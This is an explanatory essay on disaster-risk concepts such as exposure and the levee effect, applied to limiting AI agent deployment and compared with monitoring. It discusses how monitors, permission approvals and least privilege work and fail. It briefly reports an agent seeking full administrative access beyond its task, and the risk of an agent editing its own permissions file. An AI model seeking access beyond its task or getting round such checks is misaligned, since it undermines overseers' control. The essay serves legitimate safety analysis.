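Disaster specialists disagree about where early warning belongs in the risk equation. PreventionWeb describes evacuation as a way to reduce exposure and says early warning makes it possible. UNISDR's 2003 glossary instead lists both warnings and "the temporary removal of people and property from threatened locations" under preparedness. Its conventional formula for risk was hazards × vulnerability, with no separate term for exposure.

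The IPCC's chapter on coastal cities classifies early warning as accommodation, a group of measures that let people keep living by the sea and may lower exposure, vulnerability or both. CoastAdapt's *Adaptation strategies and options for managing coastal climate risks*, Australian guidance for coastal planners, also classifies early warning and evacuation as accommodation but gives the aim as lowering vulnerability.

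INFORM, an index for comparing countries' risk of humanitarian crises, has yet another arrangement. It combines hazard and exposure into one dimension and counts early warning under a separate dimension called lack of coping capacity:

**Risk = (Hazard & exposure)^⅓ × Vulnerability^⅓ × (Lack of coping capacity)^⅓**

The exponents give the three dimensions equal weight, so halving any one dimension lowers the score by about 21%. A country can therefore reduce its INFORM score by improving its warnings, but this counts as better coping capacity and leaves its exposure unchanged.

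| Framework | Where it places early warning or evacuation |
|---|---|
| PreventionWeb | Evacuation lowers exposure and depends on early warning |
| UNISDR, 2003 | Preparedness |
| IPCC, coastal cities | Accommodation, which may lower exposure, vulnerability or both |
| CoastAdapt | Accommodation, which lowers vulnerability |
| INFORM | Coping capacity |

Much of the disagreement comes from the period over which each framework measures exposure. An index that compares countries counts the people who normally live in the path of cyclones, and an evacuation plan does not change that number. An early warning lowers a family's exposure on the night of the storm if they go inland, but their usual exposure stays the same.

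Cyclone shelters are harder to classify because many stand in the danger zone. A typical one has an open ground level and a first floor about 3.7 metres up. The UN defines exposure by location, so the people inside are still exposed. But one could also say the shelter lowers their exposure, because the surge may pass beneath them, or their vulnerability, because they are in a stronger building.

### The levee effect

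Levees, sea walls and other flood defences keep water away from people without requiring them to move. The IPCC's *Figure 17.5*, which compares ways of managing risk, counts both levees and retreat as reducing exposure. UNDRR likewise lists dams and embankments alongside bans on settlement as examples of prevention.

Flood defences may increase exposure by attracting more people and property to the flood plain. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the American geographer Gilbert White argued against relying on engineering alone, on the grounds that flood losses result largely from people's decisions about where and how to build. Later researchers called the growth of settlement behind flood defences the levee effect. A levee stops the frequent small floods, so the land behind it seems safe and becomes more valuable. People build there, and when a flood overtops or breaks the levee, it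 reaches more homes than it would have before the levee was built.

Suppose a hypothetical town has 1,000 homes on land that floods once every 20 years on average, so an average of 50 homes flood each year. A levee that reduces the frequency to once every 200 years lowers that average to five. If the town then grows to 4,000 homes, the average rises to 20. The town would have to reach 10,000 homes for growth to cancel the levee's benefit and return the average to 50. But even at 4,000 homes, each flood that gets past the levee hits four times as many homes as before, which could overwhelm the emergency services.

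Recent research supports the first part of the argument, that defences attract development. The IPCC's chapter on coastal cities, citing four studies from 2015 to 2019 among other work, concludes that hard defences last for decades, attract new building and lock in exposure as towns grow. Residents then expect the protection to continue. Defences can also fail. After Cyclone Amphan damaged an embankment in southwestern Bangladesh in May 2020, the tide flooded homes behind it twice a day, as a photograph published by BGU shows.

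The evidence is weaker for the claim that levees leave people worse off overall. Governments tend to protect places that are already growing or that they expect to grow, so a town that grew behind a levee might have grown without one. PreventionWeb lists other reasons people gather on coasts and flood plains, including jobs, population growth and cultural ties. A levee increases newcomers' exposure if they would otherwise have settled on high ground, but it probably makes them safer if they would have settled on an unprotected flood plain.

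The IPCC judges that flood defences are effective for many coastal cities, at least in the short to medium term, and that they can repay their cost this century. It recommends combining hard defences with spatial planning, early warning and natural barriers to limit the remaining risk. In the invented town, a limit on new homes behind the levee would keep the average at five flooded homes a year, and a warning system would give residents of the original 1,000 homes a chance to leave if the levee failed.

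## In what ways can an AI system's deployment be limited?

The people who build or use an AI system can limit who uses it, what it is used for and where, what it connects to, and how much it can do on its own. These limits apply before anything has gone wrong, like a ban on building in a flood plain. Some lower exposure, some make the hazard less likely to arise, some make the harm less severe, and many do more than one of these.

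### Who has access

Developers can release a system in stages, starting with a small group and widening access if no serious problem appears. Anthropic took roughly this approach with auto mode, the setting in which an automatic check replaces most manual approvals in Claude Code. It tested auto mode internally and had outside specialists attack it before making it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

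A staged release lowers exposure for as long as the restriction lasts. Suppose a coding agent has a fault that deletes important files for one customer in 500. A release to 1,000 customers would harm about two of them, while a release to 100,000 would harm about 200. Starting with the smaller release spares the other 198 only if the developer finds and fixes the fault before the wider one. The first group may be too small to reveal a rare fault. One that affects a single customer in 50,000 has only about a 2% chance of appearing among the first 1,000.

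Developers can also vet users. For example, they might restrict an agent that finds software flaws to security teams whose identity and purpose they have checked. Most of the people at risk here are those whose computers a malicious user might attack, rather than the users themselves. Vetting keeps out some malicious users, so it mainly lowers the probability of an attack, which belongs to the hazard term of the risk equation. A criminal who gets through can still reach as many victims and do as much damage as before. Vetting requires the developer to keep control of the system, which is impossible with a model that anyone can download and run.

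### Which tasks and settings

Companies often limit customer-facing agents to narrow tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which draws on consultations with insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, describes two typical examples. Some agents extract information from documents that customers submit. Others answer questions by following a handbook, and refuse when they find no relevant source. The narrow scope makes these agents easier to control but less able to solve unusual problems.

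Government advice is stricter. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on AI agents with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to a summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Many organisations have already gone further and, according to CISA, are increasingly integrating agents into mission-critical environments.

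Keeping a system away from high-stakes tasks lowers the exposure of the people those tasks affect, while limiting it to tasks it does well reduces the hazard by making errors less likely. A company that confines an agent to sorting invoices, for example, may be doing both.

### Operational design domains for general-purpose AI

Engineers who build automated vehicles specify the conditions in which a vehicle should operate, such as certain roads and weather, as its operational design domain. A vehicle that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so a safety claim means little unless it specifies the conditions.

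Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. A general-purpose model has so many possible applications, and therefore so many possible harms, that nobody can assess its safety for all of them at once. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard assessment for "generic" vehicles. An AI developer or user would likewise describe each intended application under five headings and then assess its risks.

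| Attribute | What the description would cover | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field in which people use the system | Health, finance, law, journalism |
| Users and agents | The people who use, build or supervise the system, or whose data it relies on | End users, data owners, human reviewers |
| Vector | The parts and interfaces through which harm could arise or spread | Sensors, training data, the model, links to other software |
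| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system might harm disproportionately | Age, disability, race, religion |
| Assets | What the organisation needs to protect | Computing power, data, money, staff |

Khlaaf wants the description to specify people's roles. Companies often say they have a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person should do, which hides the risk that the person does very little. Khlaaf's list therefore distinguishes nine possible roles, including correcting the system, taking responsibility for its decisions and slowing it down.

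For a hospital's advice line, the description might limit the system to questions about minor ailments from adult patients, asked through the hospital's website, with a nurse ready to take over. This would lower exposure by keeping the system away from children and emergencies. It would also lower the probability of bad advice if the system does worse on the excluded questions. Other entries in the description set no limit. For example, the assessor uses the list of protected characteristics to identify which patients the system might treat worse than others.

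Writing down a design domain does not keep a system inside it. A car can use a map to check which road it is on, but it is harder for software to detect that a patient's questions about tiredness have become questions about a heart condition. A general-purpose system may therefore need a monitor to enforce the limit, in which case the limit fails whenever the monitor does. Khlaaf's proposal is mainly a method for finding risks and does not settle how to estimate the likelihood of each one.

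### AI-free zones

The strictest limit on where AI is deployed would be to keep it out of some places altogether. Maharaj's talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* proposes "AI free safe zones, both physical and online", as part of a list of preparations for AI disasters that also includes working human backups, off switches, drills and quarantine protocols.

Maharaj expects economic pressure to stop people from using an off switch unless they have a backup. A town whose clinics and shops can run without AI could switch off a faulty system without closing them. In the risk equation, the human backup makes the town less vulnerable, while the zone lowers exposure. The zone would lower exposure even to hazards that nobody has foreseen, an advantage the 2021 agenda claimed for anomaly detection.

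Maharaj mentions the zones only briefly and does not explain how they would work. A physical zone would protect its residents from machines inside it, but not from a failure at a bank or power company elsewhere that relies on AI. An online zone would need a reliable way to distinguish people from AI agents in order to keep the agents out. Consumers' agents are already starting to appear as "users" of companies' services, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*.

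### What the system connects to

An AI system can affect only what it can reach, either directly or through people who act on its output. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agents' tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Tools also range from narrow ones, which might transfer only one cryptocurrency, to general-purpose ones, which might control a whole web browser. General-purpose action tools extend an agent's reach the most.

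*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes three ways to apply least privilege, the principle that an agent should get only the access its task requires. The simplest is to give the agent fewer tools. For example, the same model might write to a database in one deployment but only read it in another. Developers can also restrict a tool the agent needs, such as by limiting a search tool to certain documents. Finally, they can make the agent write its changes to a draft, so the official record doesn't change until someone commits the draft.

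How well a restriction works depends on where developers put it. An instruction not to change certain fields works only if the model follows it. Safin and Balta recommend building the rule into the tool, which then rejects forbidden requests whatever the model does.

These measures affect different terms of the risk equation. Read-only access removes records' exposure to unwanted changes. Limiting an agent to drafts lowers the severity of its mistakes, because people can discard a bad draft. Cutting an agent off from the open web lowers the hazard, because the agent is less likely to encounter a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads. Simon Willison, who writes about software and AI, worries more about these attacks than about agents deleting the wrong files by accident.

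Ordinary users may find least privilege hard to apply because the settings in commercial products can be crude. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested several products and found no way to set permissions for ChatGPT's remote browser. ChatGPT could open a Gmail account there without the approval it needed on the user's own computer. In OpenAI's programming agent Codex, users could turn automatic review on or off for all of a session's tools at once, but not for individual tools.

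Many permission systems use technical categories, such as commands and file paths. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) instead organises permissions by everyday consequences, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. This may not make people safer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Consequence-based rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than per-action approval or review by a model. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions as they came up.

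An agent may also seek more access than its task needs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's check blocked the attempt. Here a monitor enforced least privilege, but an agent without the power to assign administrative roles could not have made the mistake.

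Limits on connections become harder to enforce when agents deal with other organisations. A company can set the permissions of every agent it runs, but must rely on contracts or platform rules for a partner's agents. It may have neither for an unknown agent on the open web, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains.

### How far the system acts on its own

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides autonomy into five levels according to the user's role. It illustrates each level with the same request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

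| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads, and the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search terms while the user does the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent summarises reports while the user analyses data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and regularly asks for advice | The agent asks which areas of the literature to explore |
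| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs sign-off | The agent asks for a password, then for approval of the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can only watch or shut it down | The agent delivers a finished report |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. In their example, the model, tools and computer stay the same at all five levels. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before every action, while a much weaker one has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day without supervision. Without this distinction, developers could treat greater autonomy as an unavoidable result of building better models. Researchers often conflate autonomy and capability too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey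 of definitions and tests, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

But developers do not fully control an agent's level of autonomy in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that it depends on the model, the user and the product. Users can switch off approvals, and a model may stop to ask a question instead of continuing. Capability also affects how much autonomy is sensible. Safin and Balta expect that a stronger model could safely do some tasks alone that a weaker one could do only with a person's approval. So autonomy and capability are separate, but they will probably tend to rise together.

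An agent can have more autonomy for some actions than for others. On *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can by default edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need confirmation to submit a workflow or to write anywhere else in the user's home folder. One reason for the limit on writing is that an agent could otherwise edit the file that contains its own permissions.

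Requiring a person's approval is a form of monitoring, and most of Anthropic's paid testers let the dangerous command through. A limit on time or steps doesn't depend on anyone's attention, and it reduces the number of unsupervised steps in which an error could go uncorrected. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of organisations with agents kept them to short runs, typically of no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

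### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body, such as a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent operates. A developer would give the body a private test version of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own tests before issuing a certificate, which would apply only to that combination of model, tools and environment. If the developer later gave the agent a tool for editing databases, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

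A certificate could help a hospital or another developer decide where to use an agent, but a lower level of autonomy is not always safer. Feng and colleagues compare two agents that can earn money, one that acts alone and one that needs a single click of approval. They judge the risks to be similar if the user simply clicks to approve.

Testing an agent's level is also difficult. Feng and colleagues propose, as an early idea, giving it a series of tasks, at first with no help from a user. If it succeeds on enough of them, it is at level 5. Otherwise the testers repeat the tasks with more and more help until it passes. This would identify an agent that stops and waits for approval. But an incompetent agent would also need a lot of help to pass, even if it were free to act alone and make mistakes. The test could therefore give a low level to a highly autonomous agent, confusing autonomy with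 capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to avoid.

### Autonomous agents that cannot alter records

Safin and Balta argue that developers should decide on autonomy and connections together. The more an agent does alone, the fewer opportunities people have to correct it, so the less power it should have to cause lasting damage. They rank an agent's reach in five steps:

1. It works only with the information in front of it.
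2. It uses safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It reads outside sources but cannot change them.
4. It makes changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts.
5. It makes changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or final submissions.

A highly autonomous agent may be acceptable if it can only read. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal dashboard. It doesn't need approval for each summary, because a mistake cannot change a law, a case file or a payment, and someone can correct the summary later. But an agent that files contracts and updates official records should have a person involved at the important steps. Safin and Balta draw curves to show which combinations of autonomy and reach are equally workable, but these are only sketches and aren't based on numerical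 data.

An agent with read-only access can still cause harm. If staff rely on a summary that leaves out a new legal duty, their organisation may break the law. An agent that can read confidential files and search the web might reveal the files' contents in its search terms. The case for read-only access is strongest when the sources are public and people check the output before acting on it. The hazard remains even then, but official records are no longer exposed to it, and most mistakes do less damage.

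One of Safin and Balta's own cases shows how developers might combine the limits. A public organisation used an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. The developers stopped it from changing anything outside that task and at first required an employee to approve each email. As the classifier became more accurate, they removed this step and sent only low-confidence cases to an expert. Greater autonomy was reasonable because the agent's reach was narrow and staff could forward misdirected documents.

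### What the limits cost developers

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had worked on the risks of AI agents. During an interview of about an hour, each developer drew a bow-tie diagram of one risk their team had tried to reduce, with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The developers then added the measures they had used against each cause and consequence.

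Many of these measures made the agent less like an agent:

| What developers limited | Number of the 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 7 | Ask the user before running a command to delete a policy |
| Environment | 8 | Provide only tools with a narrow, clearly defined purpose |
| Goals | 5 | Give the agent easier problems |
| Adaptability | 15 | Replace the agent's own planning with a fixed workflow |

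Some developers used more than one kind of limit, so the numbers add up to 35 only by coincidence. The numbers come from one diagram per developer, each about one risk, so they do not show how many of these developers had ever limited an agent's autonomy. The developers all worked at one company and may have been more aware of risks than most.

Twelve described a trade-off between reducing risk and the agent's performance. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Twenty-two mentioned engineering costs, such as building the controls and maintaining them as new attacks appeared. Six said the extra checks made their products less cost-efficient. These figures cover every kind of safeguard, including automatic checks on an agent's work, so they do not show whether limits cost more than monitoring.

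The developers also doubted how well the measures worked. One worried that an agent could break its rules, which meant that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Seventeen were concerned that their controls were inconsistent, since many of them also used language models. A validator that runs on a language model can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent it checks. Developers can avoid that problem by removing a tool, but they also lose whatever the tool was useful for.

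### How could exposure be measured?

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to counting the residents of a flood plain would be counting the people whose records, money or equipment it could affect. An agent with permission to change 50,000 patients' records would expose all 50,000 patients, even while idle. Making the agent read-only would end their exposure to altered records, but not to leaks. The large studies of agents published in 2026 don't count the people exposed, but measure tools, actions and permissions, which are easier to observe.

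Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools made up 14% of the collection but 45% of downloads. Both figures suggest that agents can reach more than they used to. Stein also estimated the stakes of the tasks these tools support, using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

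A download shows that someone installed a tool, but not whether an agent used it. The data leave out many tools that run remotely, and may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. A language model classified the tools, and people who checked its work agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, and 72% on whether it was general-purpose.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool actions by agents built on its models and found that 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, but the true share may be lower because Claude made the classifications and tended to overestimate human involvement. People were also less involved in the most complex tasks (67%) than in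 the simplest (87%).

The 0.8% figure depends on which actions count as irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, whereas Safin and Balta treated their agent's emails to other departments as reversible. Both choices make sense, because a colleague can forward a misdirected document, but a company cannot take back what a customer has read. To compare exposure across products, researchers would have to classify such cases the same way.

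Users can also change the permissions a product starts with. When Claude Code still asked for approval by default, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

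Auto mode suspends those broad rules, so commands that used to run unchecked now go through an automatic check, while people approve fewer commands by hand. Researchers who measured autonomy only by human approvals would conclude that Claude Code's users had loosened their control, even where more of the agent's commands were checked.

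## Which lowers exposure more directly, monitoring or limiting deployment?

Limiting deployment lowers exposure more directly than monitoring. If a company never lets an AI agent make payments, the agent cannot send money to the wrong account. A monitor prevents the same loss only if it detects the error in time for a person or a program to stop the transfer. Limiting deployment can still be the worse choice, because the company loses the work the agent would have done well, and the limit prevents little harm if most of the harm comes from tasks the agent still performs.

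### Three tests of directness

One measure lowers exposure more directly than another if fewer steps have to succeed and nobody has to recognise the hazard as it arises or respond before the harm occurs. These tests adapt a distinction between passive and other safeguards in chemical plants. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, uses "Detect, Decide, Deflect" as a memory aid for what a safeguard must do to stop a developing accident. Passive safeguards do not have to detect or decide. For example, a dike, the wall around a storage tank, holds back a spill without anything having to detect it.

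| Test | Monitoring the agent's payments | Giving the agent no access to payments |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must succeed | Cover the payment, detect the error, raise the alarm, stop the transfer | Remove the access and keep it removed |
| Must anyone recognise the hazard as it arises? | Yes, in each case | No, but someone must have judged payments too risky |
| Must anyone respond in time? | Yes, unless a program blocks the payment | No |

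Every extra step lowers the chance of success, because the steps' probabilities multiply, as in the monitoring formula. Plant engineers often overrate such chains by leaving steps out. Dowell still sees safety studies that list a safeguard only by an alarm's code, such as "PAHH-702", although the alarm only helps if an operator closes a valve. Everyone who might be on shift, including holiday cover, needs training, and someone has to check that the valve isn't chained open or blocked by a branch growing through its wheel. A company that lists "monitoring" as a safeguard for its AI agent, without naming who acts on the alerts, makes the same omission.

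HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. It accepts a lower failure rate only where a company has taken exceptional care over things like alarms, instructions and training. By that standard, the hypothetical company whose staff handled 80% of true alarms in time was not doing especially badly.

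Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines", where a success rate *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% has one nine and 99.9% has three. A monitor that depends on an operator who fails one time in ten cannot provide more than one nine, however good its detector is. An automatic block does not need an operator but still depends on the detector.

Limits also require some foresight, since someone has to decide what to exclude. But that person can decide that payments are too risky without knowing whether an error would come from a misread invoice, a malicious instruction in an email or a backdoor in the model. Removing the agent's access to payments protects against all three, but not against an unforeseen hazard in its remaining tasks, where an anomaly detector might help.

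How directly a measure lowers exposure is only part of how good it is. Switching the agent off would do well on all three tests, but it would be foolish for most companies. To find the better measure, companies have to compare the harm each one prevents with its drawbacks, including the benefits they give up.

### "What you don't have, can't leak"

Safety engineers generally try to eliminate a hazard before they try to manage it. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, made the best-known case for this in a 1977 lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Kletz asked whether plants really needed such large stocks of flammable or toxic materials, and whether safer ones would do. The approach became known as inherently safer design. In an account for AIChE (2012), the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Dennis Hendershot sorts safety measures into four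 types:

- **Inherent** measures remove the hazard or greatly reduce it, for example by using a less toxic chemical.
- **Passive** measures, such as a dike, work without any device having to function.
- **Active** measures, such as sprinklers and automatic shut-offs, have to operate when needed.
- **Procedural** measures rely on people following rules and training.

Hendershot considers inherent and passive measures the most robust and reliable, but says a comprehensive programme needs all four.

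Kletz's maxim about leaks concerns the hazard itself. With less chemical in the tank, any leak is smaller, wherever people live. But an AI agent that can no longer make payments is still as prone to errors as before. That limit is closer to another of Kletz's sayings, which Edwards (2022) quotes in *Words from the Wise*: "People who are not there cannot be killed". Edwards faults the plant at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands, both for unnecessarily storing a large quantity of a dangerous chemical and for having many people living too close.

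Engineers treat separating people from hazards and eliminating hazards as closely related ideas. Edwards puts both at the top of Kletz's list of priorities. Another AIChE article gives an ancient example of inherently safer design, in which people build a riverside village on high ground instead of managing the flood risk with dikes and walls.

Official rankings follow the same principle. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US institute for research on workplace safety, starts with eliminating the hazard and ends with protective equipment. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard for military systems, ranks measures in decreasing order of effectiveness:

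1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Change the design so that an accident is less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, which in general interrupt an accident or reduce its risk.
4. Add warning devices that detect the danger and alert people.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

On this list, a monitor that automatically blocks an agent's payment would probably count as an engineered feature, while one that alerts an employee would probably count as a warning device. The 2021 agenda's example of monitoring, a wet-floor sign, would be in the bottom group. The standard's "eliminated" probability level applies only to hazards that are no longer present, so warnings and training cannot move a hazard to that level.

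In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply the principle to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They call eliminating hazards the first line of defence but accept that this may not always be possible with such complex systems. When it isn't, developers have to make harm less likely or less severe, and one of the paper's suggestions is to restrict who can use the model.

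Kletz objected that designers had accepted whatever stock of dangerous chemicals a process called for without thinking about it. He did not want to ban plants with large stocks, and he allowed that alternatives might often be impossible and that good design and operation could keep essential stocks under control. Hendershot adds that the property that makes something dangerous may also make it useful, as with petrol's flammability. Similarly, an agent's ability to pay suppliers may be the reason the company bought the agent.

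These rankings reflect engineering judgement more than measured comparisons, and they are based on effectiveness, not cost. The Department of Defense's own instruction is to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. Whether a company should exclude its agent from a task therefore depends on numbers that can't be found in a general ranking.

### When does exclusion avert more loss?

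In the earlier example, an agent carried out 100,000 tasks a month and made harmful errors in 100 of them. Monitoring averted 72 of those errors. Now suppose the agent does three kinds of task, with the same error rate but very different amounts of harm per error.

| Task | Tasks a month | Errors | Cost of each error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | 80,000 | 80 | $10 | $800 |
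| Edit records | 15,000 | 15 | $1,000 | $15,000 |
| Move money | 5,000 | 5 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | | $515,800 |

Payments make up 5% of the tasks but about 97% of the expected loss. If the monitor prevents 72% of the loss from each kind of task, the company's options compare as follows.

| Measure | Expected loss that remains | Share averted |
|---|---|---|
| None | $515,800 | 0% |
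| Monitor every task | $144,424 | 72% |
| Exclude payments | $15,800 | 96.9% |
| Exclude payments and monitor the rest | $4,424 | 99.1% |

Excluding payments does much better than monitoring here because the expensive errors all come from one small group of tasks. If every error instead cost $5,158, the total loss would be the same. Excluding payments would be just as direct, but it would avert only five errors out of 100, or 5% of the loss, while monitoring would still avert 72%.

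A general rule follows. Let *L* be the total expected loss, *s* the share of it that comes from the excluded tasks, and *m* the share that monitoring averts. Exclusion averts *sL* and monitoring averts *mL*, so:

**Exclusion averts more than monitoring when *s* > *m***

With the other costs as in the first table, exclusion would avert more than this monitor only if payment errors cost more than about $8,100 each.

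*m* is a share of the loss, not of the errors. A monitor that averts 72 errors could avert as little as $720, if all 72 were reading errors, or as much as $515,520, if they included every error in payments and records. A sensible company would therefore have staff check payment alerts first. If staff handled all of those alerts in time, a monitor with 90% recall would avert $450,000 of the payment losses on average. Checking them first is a large improvement at little cost, but excluding payments would avert $500,000.

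Averages also don't show how often large losses occur. If the agent makes five payment errors in a month and the monitoring chain has a 72% chance of stopping each one, there is an 81% chance that at least one gets through. A large firm might absorb a $100,000 loss most months, but a single loss of that size might put a small firm out of business.

### Lost benefits, leaks and shared failures

If the company excludes payments, it loses whatever it saves by having the agent make them. When the company already monitors the agent, payment errors still cost it $140,000 a month, or $28 for each of the 5,000 payments, so exclusion is worthwhile only if the agent saves less than $28 per payment. Without monitoring, the threshold would be $100. A good monitor therefore weakens the case for a limit, because it leaves less harm for the limit to prevent.

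The calculation is different when other people bear the loss. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". As Feakins and colleagues explain, whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when the effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under that principle, a company could not justify endangering strangers with savings that only slightly exceeded the expected harm.

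Someone still has to make the payments. Suppose employees take over and make a $100,000 error once in every 2,000 payments, which is half the agent's error rate. Their errors cost $250,000 a month, bringing the company's total loss to $265,800. If the company monitored the agent instead, the total would be $144,424. Unless the company also monitors its employees' payments, excluding the agent is safer only if employees make fewer than one such error in about 3,900 payments.

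Limits can also let some losses through. An agent with no access to payments may still be able to edit a supplier's record. If it enters the wrong account number, the payment system will send the money there. If a tenth of the original payment losses still occur by such routes, they add $50,000, and excluding payments leaves $65,800, which is still less than half of what monitoring leaves. The rule becomes *s*(1 − leak) > *m*, where "leak" is the share of the excluded losses that still occurs. In this example, exclusion averts more than monitoring if the leak is below about 26%.

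Using both measures should help with leaks, because the monitor can catch some of what gets past the limit. If it catches 72% of both the leaked losses and the rest, $18,424 remains. But the two measures may fail together, a possibility that multiplying their failure rates ignores. The monitor might treat the change of account number as a routine edit, for the same reason that the developers didn't think to forbid it. If it misses every leak of this kind, $54,424 remains, about three times as much.

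To avoid this problem, chemical engineers count safeguards separately only if they are independent of each other and of whatever started the accident, as Dowell explains. A second AI model is often not independent of the first. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) discuss how to manage autonomous AI in operations such as hospitals and supply chains. They call "AI checks AI" a weak safeguard because the two models often share the same data and blind spots. They recommend checks from outside the language model, such as statistical monitoring and fixed rules about which actions the model may take.

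### Dangers that nobody has mapped

A general-purpose AI model has too many possible uses for anyone to mark off the dangerous ones the way flood planners can mark off land that floods. Feakins and colleagues note that it is still unclear which hazardous events the developers of frontier systems should identify. It is hard to see what a developer should exclude if nobody knows which uses are dangerous.

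One approach is to start with what people could lose. A company knows that a wrong payment by its agent costs more than a wrong summary, even if it can't predict how the agent will fail. The Department of Defense treats software similarly. Its standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, so the department assesses how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. The most demanding category is for software that controls dangerous equipment and leaves no chance to detect a problem and intervene safely in time. Software that neither controls such equipment nor supplies safety information needs no safety-specific testing. A designer can therefore lower the risk by giving software less control, without predicting its mistakes. According to AcqNotes, a reference website about US defence procurement, the standard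 also covers AI and autonomous systems.

Another approach is to identify the safe uses instead of the dangerous ones. In industries such as nuclear power, operators write a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular application in a particular environment. An AI developer could likewise permit only the uses covered by a safety case. The developer would not have to list every danger, but this could exclude many harmless uses that nobody has assessed.

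Neither monitoring nor limiting deployment works well when the harm comes from information. A chatbot that only answers questions has no payment system to disconnect, and its bad advice could affect anyone who follows it. Developers can restrict its topics or users, but a harmful question may look much like a harmless one. The objection is strong here, and monitoring may be the more practical way to find out how people are being harmed.

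### Limits that depend on monitoring

Dowell shows how a dike, which seems to be a model passive safeguard, can come to depend on detection. Engineers typically build a dike to hold 110% of the contents of the largest tank inside it, which is enough if that tank leaks. But if a pipeline keeps filling an overflowing tank, the dike will eventually overflow too unless someone notices and stops the flow. The dike's reliability then depends partly on that person's, and Dowell asks whether an operator on rounds would see the spill in time in the middle of the night or in a snowstorm.

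Limits on AI systems can have the same weakness. A company might cap each of its agent's payments at $1,000, assuming that no single mistake could then cost very much. But an agent stuck in a loop could send 500 payments, totaling up to $500,000, so the company also needs to track how many payments the agent makes.

But adding up payments is much easier than judging whether each one is a mistake. A program can track the day's total and refuse to go over $5,000 without understanding any of the invoices. Enforcing this limit does require monitoring, but the monitoring is simple and raises few false alarms. The advantage disappears when enforcing the limit requires understanding what people say, as it does for a hospital advice line limited to minor ailments.

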